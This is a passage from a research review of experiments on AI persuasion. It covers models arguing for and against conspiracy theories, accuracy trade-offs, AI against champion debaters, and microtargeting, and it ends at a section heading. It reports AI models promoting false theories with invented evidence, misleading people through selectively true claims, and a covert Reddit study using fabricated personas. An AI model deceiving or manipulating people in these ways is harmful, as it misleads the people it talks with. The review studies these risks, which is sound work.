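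In the second experiment, participants said beforehand how many arguments against their theory they had already heard, and how good those arguments were. If the effect came from new information, it should have been smaller for people who had heard many arguments, but it was about the same. People who considered the earlier arguments weak changed less, by 9.4 points compared with 16.4 for those who thought better of them (one standard deviation either side of the average). The researchers suggest that most arguments people come across are generic, so even someone who has heard many may never have heard an answer to their own reasons. But some people who thought the earlier arguments weak may dismiss any argument against their theory.

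Relevant evidence in this sense does not have to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory also raised belief in it.

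## Whether the claims have to be true

The ablations in *Just the Facts* showed that a model loses most of its persuasive effect when it cannot use facts. This may be because people recognise good evidence, which is easier to find for true claims than for false ones, or because they respond to anything that looks like relevant evidence, true or not. The first explanation implies that models persuade because they have learned a great deal about the world, while the second requires only that they have learned to produce claims that sound relevant.

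### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for the theory or against it. They started with undecided people to make the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the model arguing against a theory nearly always defended the correct position.

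The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards that was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The interval around the difference is consistent with an average advantage for the truth of at most about 1 point. The second experiment gave the same instructions to the ordinary GPT-4o, and the corresponding effects were 11.9 and 12.9 points. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

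Participants in both experiments also thought the model promoting the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the model arguing against the theory got better ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence either way.

### Requiring accurate information

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing against the theories hardly changed, at 11.0 points, but its effect when arguing for them fell to 4.6 points.

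The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but with 64% of the ordinary model's effect, or about 7.6 points. The average of the two is

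0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points,

which is close to the measured 4.6. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the failures to promote the theory for about 3. Costello and colleagues put more weight on the failures.

Conversations in the second and third experiments were about the same length and contained about 12 specific, checkable claims each, but the share of false claims among those supporting the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. A model limited to accurate claims could still find plenty to say for a false theory, but its arguments were less convincing. The truth had an advantage here because the limit restricted what the model could say, not because listeners spotted the falsehoods when the model was free to use them.

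A model can use mostly true statements to lead people toward a false conclusion. In the quarter of each experiment's promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. A fact-checker who examined each statement separately might find little to object to.

The comparison between the second and third experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within them. The researchers recruited the two samples separately, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers also didn't preregister the third experiment. But within it, they randomly assigned which side the model took, so the gap between 4.6 and 11.0 points is sound evidence that the restricted model argued better for the truth than against it.

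### Newer models and GPT-5.2

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their usual safeguards in place, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories very effectively.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
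| GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate information only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's and Gemini's, and Claude was at least as good at promoting the theories. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher share of false claims didn't guarantee a larger effect.

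GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories when instructed to. It argued against them in 62.5% of these conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. The paper describes this as almost complete refusal, although the model did try to promote the theory about a fifth of the time. GPT-5.2 could argue persuasively, so its behaviour shows that a capable model need not be equally useful to both sides, depending on how its developer trains it.

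### Corrections and large changes of belief

After a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model might have used false information. A separate GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims from the conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending slightly below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their new doubts persisted.

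False persuasion was therefore easier to undo than true persuasion. But participants got the correction immediately, from a model that had the whole exchange as input, along with an admission that the AI might have misled them. Few people misled by a chatbot in ordinary life would get such help. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the admission from that of the rebuttal.

Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one, an advantage for the truth that the average effects don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment showed the same pattern. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit,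 while the opposing model persuaded fewer people to give it up almost entirely.

The rating scale may explain part of this difference. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only those who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far.

The advantage was much clearer in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the share who would probably post in support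 rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

Private belief doesn't explain the difference, because the truth had this advantage even among people whose belief hadn't moved in the direction the model argued for. People may be more careful about what they publish than about what they believe, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, people only stated their intentions about imaginary posts, and the gap might be smaller for real ones.

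### Accuracy in political conversations

Conspiracy theories are an extreme case, since one side is nearly always wrong. In the *Levers* experiments, models argued about policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to grade the accuracy of the models' claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its grades correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The team counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate, a fairly lenient standard because a half-true claim could pass, and 81% of the claims met it.

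Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| What changed | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of other prompts, GPT-4o (March 2025) | +3.6 pp | 78% to 62% |
| Information prompt instead of other prompts, GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | +5.0 pp | 82% to 72% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | down 12.5 pp |
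| Reward model chooses replies, open Llama models | +2.3 pp | down 2.2 pp |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open Llama models | no clear change | up 4.9 pp |
| Instruction to fabricate, largest Llama model | no clear change | down 2.5 pp |

This trade-off does not mean that the false claims made the model more persuasive. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation instead of 9. At the accuracy rates in the table, its accurate claims rose from about 7 to 17 and its inaccurate ones from about 2 to 11. Either increase could have produced the extra persuasion. A model asked for many facts may run out of those it has learned well and use less reliable ones.

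The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy does not always occur. Among the open models given the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off appeared mainly when developers or researchers changed the post-training or instructions of an already capable model.

To test whether falsehood itself makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to fabricate. This prompt was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. But it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so what the model told people differed very little between the two prompts. Across all the conditions, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims went with greater persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The evidence suggests that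 inaccuracy is a by-product of making more claims, though the direct test was too weak to settle this.

Even as a by-product, inaccuracy can be substantial. The team used machine learning to identify the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization, and estimated their effect at 15.9 percentage points. With these combinations, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition.

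In the 2026 trials against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. But with only 13 groups, part of that gap could be chance, and the two numbers are hard to separate because persuaders who make more claims usually make a larger number of accurate ones too.

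Participants were hardly more suspicious when a larger share of the claims they heard was inaccurate. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between these ratings and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### When listeners can resist a false claim

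People do resist some false arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants chose one of two answers and rated their confidence, then discussed some of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer.

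The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant, and the participant could not tell from the model's earlier record whether it was right. Participants switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was correct and 71% of the time when it was wrong. This gap grew with how sure participants had been, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%.

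Most of that increase came from people who were confidently right. The model's estimated chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% when the person was 50% confident to 60% when they were 90% confident. For people with wrong answers, it fell only from 83% to 77%. Someone who knows the subject can presumably use that knowledge to find the flaw in a false argument, which someone who is guessing can't do. This would explain why GPT-4o was, on average, no more persuasive when arguing for the truth in the conspiracy experiments, which deliberately recruited people who were unsure.

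The quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* fits this account. Compared with people who took the quiz alone, participants chose the right answer about 19 points more often when Claude steered them towards it, and the wrong answer about 16 points more often when Claude steered them towards that.

The finding about confidence is exploratory, and part of the overall advantage for true positions arose because models sometimes abandoned the false positions they had been assigned. Across all conversations, they did this in 8.0% of those where the assigned position was false, but gave up a true position in only one of 1,467. Excluding these cases from the pooled conversations made the overall advantage statistically uncertain, although the link with confidence became stronger. Jones and colleagues also note that the true answer was usually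 the one the model would have given anyway. Models may argue better for answers that their training already makes likely, which would help true claims only where those answers are correct.

Confidence is also an unreliable defence. Only 21% of participants' first answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

### Learned facts and learned arguments

These results weaken the claim that models persuade because their training taught them what is true. Training gives a model names, figures, studies and familiar arguments, but listeners' responses do not depend reliably on whether these are accurate. Training text that includes arguments against a conspiracy theory usually includes arguments for it too. Accurate knowledge matters most when a model's developer or instructions require it to be truthful, because it then has to find real evidence for its position.

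Events too recent to appear in the training text can also be used to test how much learned facts contribute to persuasion. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants who held conspiratorial views about the event talked with a model that tried to change their minds, talked with one about something unrelated, or read a list of the known facts.

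The persuasive conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the unrelated ones. The lists lowered it by only about 1 point. Almost nothing was public about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts and reasoning in conversations about that shooting than in those about older theories. It more often urged people to wait for evidence, asked what would change their minds and directed them to credible sources.

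A model can therefore reduce a conspiracy belief without having learned the facts of the case. It may do better when it has learned them, since conversations about older theories in *Just the Facts* lowered belief by roughly 10 to 13 points relative to the control group. But the participants, theories and models differed between the studies, so the difference in their results is only a rough estimate of how much established facts help.

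## Speed and volume: AI against champion debaters

People can also look up facts and argue from them, so a supply of factual claims does not by itself explain why AI would out-persuade a well-prepared human. But a person cannot match an AI's throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time. In their 2026 debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who were good at finding and using evidence, then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as those people did.

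### The human opponents

Three of the paper's four studies measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations. Participants discussed one of ten British policies, each presented with a drawback. One was to raise the state pension age, even if this keeps people with tough jobs at work until they are nearly 70. As each participant arrived, software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or a control conversation. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

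The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All had instructions to argue by presenting information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments with 19 models.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
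| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Four days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners came from a separate contest in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 persuasive conversations over three weeks. The most persuasive people advanced through four rounds, and the team invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI.

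All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group then argued for the same positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

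Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The first two groups also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's. A debater who matched the AI would have earned £15 a conversation, but on average they earned about £8.50.

### AI's lead

The AI systems moved opinion by an average of 12.9 pp, about one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did. The leads in the table compare each human group with the AI's average across all three studies. In the first study alone, the AI's lead over the debaters was larger, at 6.0 pp.

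The debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random laypeople, so skill and preparation clearly helped the humans. Long professional experience seems to have helped less, since the canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners. What the canvassers had learned on the job may not have carried over to typed conversation.

A few people could have been as persuasive as the AI without the group average showing it, so the team also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a debater, which was 4.0 pp below the AI's average in those studies. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first study, so the method pulls individual results towards the group's average to limit the role of luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16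 such estimates if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less about the policy and 5.4 pp among those who knew more. This small difference is consistent with AI winning by telling people things they don't know, though better-informed people may also hold firmer views. The lead varied more with people's initial views. It was 8.7 pp among those fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 pp among those fairly favourable, who had less room to increase their support.

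About 5% of participants left after meeting their partner but before giving a final rating. In the first two studies, people with human partners left more often, which could have distorted the comparison. The AI still did better than the human partners when the team made the least favourable assumptions about who had left.

### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for a second study, and 43 returned.

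The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, marked with how far each person's opinion had moved, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then argued for the same positions again.

After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Coached debaters were still the most persuasive human group in the study, at 9.7 pp, but the AI's effect was 4.1 pp larger.

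The debaters' 54% increase in claims was small in absolute terms. After eight hours of watching how the AI argued, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to fewer than five, while the AI made about 37.

Typing speed is one reason. In the first study, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, or roughly 34 words a minute including reading and thinking time. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would have taken more than eight minutes, over half of a typical conversation.

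### Slowing the AI down

The second study also included a version of the AI with limits on the length and speed of its replies. The software delayed each reply by a random time that averaged about 92 seconds.

Length was harder to control, because models that are told to write about 50 words often write more or fewer. The team therefore changed the requested length each day to correct for what had happened so far. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average to date and *p* is the share of the data already collected, the next target is

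(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the debaters' average is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In practice, the constrained AI averaged about 55 words, close to the debaters' average.

Once constrained, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6), so the study could have missed a small advantage for either side. The constrained AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained one (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the constraints must have caused this drop.

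When constrained to a human pace, the AI was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters who had prepared for weeks. If its effect equalled theirs, it moved opinion by about 9.7 percentage points, some 70% of what the unconstrained AI achieved in the same study. Superhuman speed and volume therefore account for the AI's lead over the best human persuaders, but not for most of its persuasive effect.

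### How much the missing claims explain

The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is why it became less persuasive, and participants' ratings of their partners give that view some support. Ratings of how strong the partner's arguments were and how much the participant had learned fell most, by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human.

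Ratings of enjoyment fell less than ratings of learning with the slower AI, which suggests that tedium alone doesn't explain why it persuaded less. But as in the 19-model experiments, such ratings may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

The close link between claims and persuasive effect across the 13 groups of persuaders also held among the versions of the AI alone. But if claims were worth a fixed amount, the AI should have lost more than it did. It made 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 pp, so each missing claim cost

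4.2 / 25 ≈ 0.17 pp.

In the 19-model experiments, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the AI would have lost 7.5 pp. The two studies may not have counted claims in quite the same way, but diminishing returns are a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. The thirtieth fact in a 14-minute conversation probably persuades less than the third, especially if the model presents its best evidence first.

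If each doubling of claims instead has the same effect, the 4.2 pp loss is about 2.6 pp per doubling, since going from 12 claims to 37 takes about 1.6 doublings. Comparing the basic and information prompts in the 19-model experiments gave only about 1.2 pp per doubling. At that rate, the missing claims would explain about 2 pp of the loss, and other effects of the limits would have to explain the rest.

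The coaching result is weak evidence against the idea that making more claims increases persuasion. If each claim adds 0.17 to 0.30 percentage points, 1.6 extra claims would have made the debaters 0.3 to 0.5 points more persuasive, far too little for the study to detect. Even if doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points, the expected gain was only about 1.6 points, which the study had roughly an even chance of missing.

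The tie itself is a tougher problem for the claim-count explanation. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation and the constrained AI made about 12, in slightly shorter messages. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI would have won by about 3.6 pp, at 2.6 pp per doubling, which is well outside the interval. The debaters must have made up for having fewer claims in some other way, perhaps by choosing facts that suited the person or by answering objections better, but the study does not establish how.

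### Comparing AI and humans at the same number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the gap between AI and humans after adjusting for the logarithm of the number of claims. Almost all of the original gap disappeared. Excluding the constrained AI, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, with an interval from 3.0 pp less to 1.1 pp more.

This is weaker support than it appears. Debaters typically made about three claims and the unconstrained AI about 37, so very few human and AI conversations had similar numbers of claims. The estimate therefore relies heavily on the assumed shape of the curve between them. The constrained AI fills part of that gap, and with it included, humans were an estimated 1.4 pp more persuasive at the same number of claims (interval from 0.1 less to 3.0 more). That lead is not statistically clear, but it supports the same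 conclusion as the tie.

Nobody assigned the number of claims at random, so the adjustment also leaves other differences in place. For example, someone who knows a policy well may both state more facts and explain them better, and the number of claims could partly reflect that knowledge.

The results also don't settle why making more claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations: each claim may persuade a little, more claims may raise the chance that one suits the listener, or a long list may seem like a strong case. These explanations lead to different predictions, which nobody has yet tested in these conversations. If listeners treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, weak or irrelevant claims should help almost as much as good ones. If more claims help by raising the chance of including the one fact that matters to a listener, a persuader who could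 guess that fact would need very few. The debaters' success with five claims fits the second explanation best, though it is a single result.

### What else the limits changed

The team limited length and speed together, so the test does not show which mattered. Shortening the replies also reduced both the information and the amount of fluent prose in them. A long, well-organised answer might impress people whatever facts it contains. It also has room to respond to everything the participant wrote, while a 55-word reply may have to leave most of it unanswered.

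The delay may also have mattered because it gave participants a minute and a half to think of objections, or to get bored and look at something else, while an AI that answers at once keeps them reading its case. But people may see a pause as a sign of thought, which would have helped the constrained AI.

Researchers could separate these effects by testing two more versions of the AI, one that writes long replies slowly and one that writes short replies instantly. If information matters most, the long, slow version should keep most of the AI's advantage. A third version could write 294 words with only a few factual claims, to test whether length persuades without information.

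Another study, *Just the Facts*, found that short replies could succeed, but this seems to be only partial evidence against the importance of volume. Those replies still averaged nearly 200 words, more than three times the length of the constrained AI's, which left room for more claims. Cutting a reply from 400 words to 200 may remove mostly padding, while cutting it to 55 removes evidence.

The effect of polished prose is easier to judge in formal debate. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The five judges of each debate generally rated the model higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher for evidence or convincingness. It won 51.2% of its debates and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Better presentation without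 better evidence was therefore enough to match good human debaters, but not to clearly beat them. However, the judges were assessing who had argued better, and the model was older than most of those in the debater study.

Speed should matter much less on an internet forum, because people can take as long as they like to write a post. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The GPT-4o accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's real users.

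Fast typing cannot explain that result, so AI may have advantages that the throughput test didn't capture. But the accounts also used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and claims of personal experience may have made them more convincing. Also, most forum users are not champion debaters.

### How far the lead depends on typed chat

Some of the AI's advantage came from the rules of the conversations. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. They had to write every message from scratch during their own turn, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them. A campaign worker who answers voters by text message could keep a file of prepared answers and send a 300-word one in seconds. Since throughput accounted for the AI's lead over the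 debaters, such a file might close part of the gap.

An AI would also lose most of its speed advantage if it read its case aloud, because people talk several times faster than the debaters typed, and a listener can take in only so much. People speaking face to face can build rapport in ways that text doesn't allow. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than any of them.

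Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that AI reliably beat the experts in these studies but calls the set-ups contrived. In autumn 2026, Linch estimated that AI's persuasive ability lies somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Linch's main reason is that AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect in the real world than the experiments suggest.

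Part of that disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, holding attention and spreading new ideologies, none of which can be measured in an experiment with a 14-minute chat about pensions. The effects outside experiments may also be weak because people rarely agree to sit through a political argument with a chatbot, which participants in the experiments were paid to do.

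### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back and asked for their opinions again. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two studies, and five months since those in the third.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 15% |
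| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |

Most of the change had faded, and the AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 to 1.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the 19-model experiments, in which more than half of GPT-4o's effect had faded after a month.

A larger share of the AI's effect appears to have lasted, but this is less certain than it looks in the last column. If the humans' remaining effect were 1.4 pp instead of 0.4 pp, their share would be 19%, higher than the AI's. The team had not preregistered the follow-up, and the people who answered it may have differed from those who did not.

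The follow-up also cannot show why the effect faded. Participants may have forgotten the facts, or remembered them but heard good arguments for the other side. The conversations were one-off, whereas people who use a chatbot every day could hear the same case many times. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

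## Knowing who the user is

The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI while making fewer than half as many factual claims, perhaps because they chose facts that suited the person they were talking to. A language model could do the same if its context window contained information about that person, such as their age, political party or reasons for disagreeing.

Political campaigns have long tried to match messages to voters, a practice known as microtargeting. The main obstacle was writing a separate message for every voter, which language models can do in seconds. But microtargeting works only if different people respond to different arguments. If the best case for a policy persuades young renters and retired farmers about equally, a persuader gains little by knowing which group a listener belongs to.

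### Debates with and without personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 US adults debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Software randomly assigned each person an opponent, a topic and a side. In half the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to craft more convincing arguments.

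The debaters had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The 30 topics fell into three groups by how strongly people felt about them. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues gave an example from each group: keeping the penny, using animals in research, and considering race in college admissions.

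The results compare each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the humans had been equally persuasive, each would have come out ahead half the time, which is odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, and the matching percentage is

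1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%.

No participant debated both GPT-4 and a human, so each comparison pairs one participant's debate against GPT-4 with another's debate against a human. The 64.4% excludes ties, in which both opponents were equally persuasive. If 40% of pairs were ties, for example, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in about 39% of all pairs and the human in about 21%. The figure also isn't the share of GPT-4's opponents who changed their minds.

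The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 given personal data with humans who had none, so it includes any other advantages GPT-4 had over people. Readers often attribute it to the personal data alone. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, describe it as the gain over a persuader without such data.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates that data's effect. The original paper wrongly reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the increase in odds at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). They now say that this comparison cannot establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. The data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

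It is also unclear how the data would have helped. GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the six facts, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts influenced which issues it raised. Humans given the same facts did no better than other humans, though they had no extra time to work out how to use them.

The debate format was also unusual in that participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side. They tended to finish closer to that side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. GPT-4 also wrote less than its opponents because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Its success in this study therefore did not depend on writing more, as AI's lead over the champion debaters did.

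### Tailored messages against generic ones

The year before, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had tested whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive, with a much larger sample. The 8,587 US adults first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on one of four issues. Some messages were generic, written without any of these facts. Others were tailored to between one and nine of the participant's own facts, or to the same number of false ones. All participants then gave their opinions.

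| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to true facts | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 pp | 8.02 pp | 8.03 pp |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 pp | 7.29 pp | 4.21 pp |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 pp | 5.62 pp | 0.96 pp |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 pp | 0.41 pp | 0.14 pp |
| Average | 6.20 pp | 4.83 pp | 3.12 pp |

On average, the generic messages did slightly better than the correctly tailored ones, but the difference could be chance (P = 0.23). The P value implies an interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 pp for the effect of tailoring, so tailoring probably added less than one point, if anything. Each additional fact used was associated with a gain of only 0.13 pp, which was not statistically significant, and no single fact was more useful than the others.

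In the NATO results, messages tailored to their reader were much more persuasive than messages tailored to someone else, so the fit between message and reader mattered. But the generic message was more persuasive than either, so tailoring was still a poor choice. Asking GPT-4 to tailor its case may have led it away from its strongest argument, and accurate facts about the reader may have made up for only part of that loss.

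Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons for the overall result. The most persuasive case for a policy may depend on the policy rather than the reader. GPT-4 may represent a group's beliefs inaccurately. Even if it represents the average Democrat accurately, it may write for a stereotype that many actual Democrats find off-putting.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that the messages were not personalized enough and that simple demographic facts provided too little information for the test. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point. Participants were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say that a correctly tailored message would persuade people somewhat like themselves. They answer the second by arguing that party, age and race strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns have this information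 about voters but not detailed psychological profiles.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also compared generic and tailored messages, and added conversations. The researchers were testing two theories. Customization holds that arguments work better when they fit the listener's traits and beliefs. Elaboration holds that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument, which a conversation might lead them to do. The researchers therefore expected the generic message to persuade least, the tailored one somewhat more and the conversations most.

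In two experiments, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views, on immigration in one (1,862 people) and on politics in school classrooms in the other (1,819 people). Except when writing the generic message, it had each person's answers to a background questionnaire on topics including religion, income, occupation, home town, party and ideology.

Nearly every version moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Contrary to expectations, neither the tailored message nor the conversations clearly beat the generic message. The weakest approach was motivational interviewing, in which GPT-4 introduced no arguments and asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so tailoring might still have had a smaller benefit.

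One of the team's checks suggests why tailoring added so little. GPT-4o summarized the main argument of each message in one sentence, and the summaries of generic and tailored messages were very similar. Argyle and colleagues wanted this similarity so that differences in argument would not distort their comparison. But it also suggests that the background facts changed GPT-4's presentation more than its arguments.

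### Personality and charitable giving

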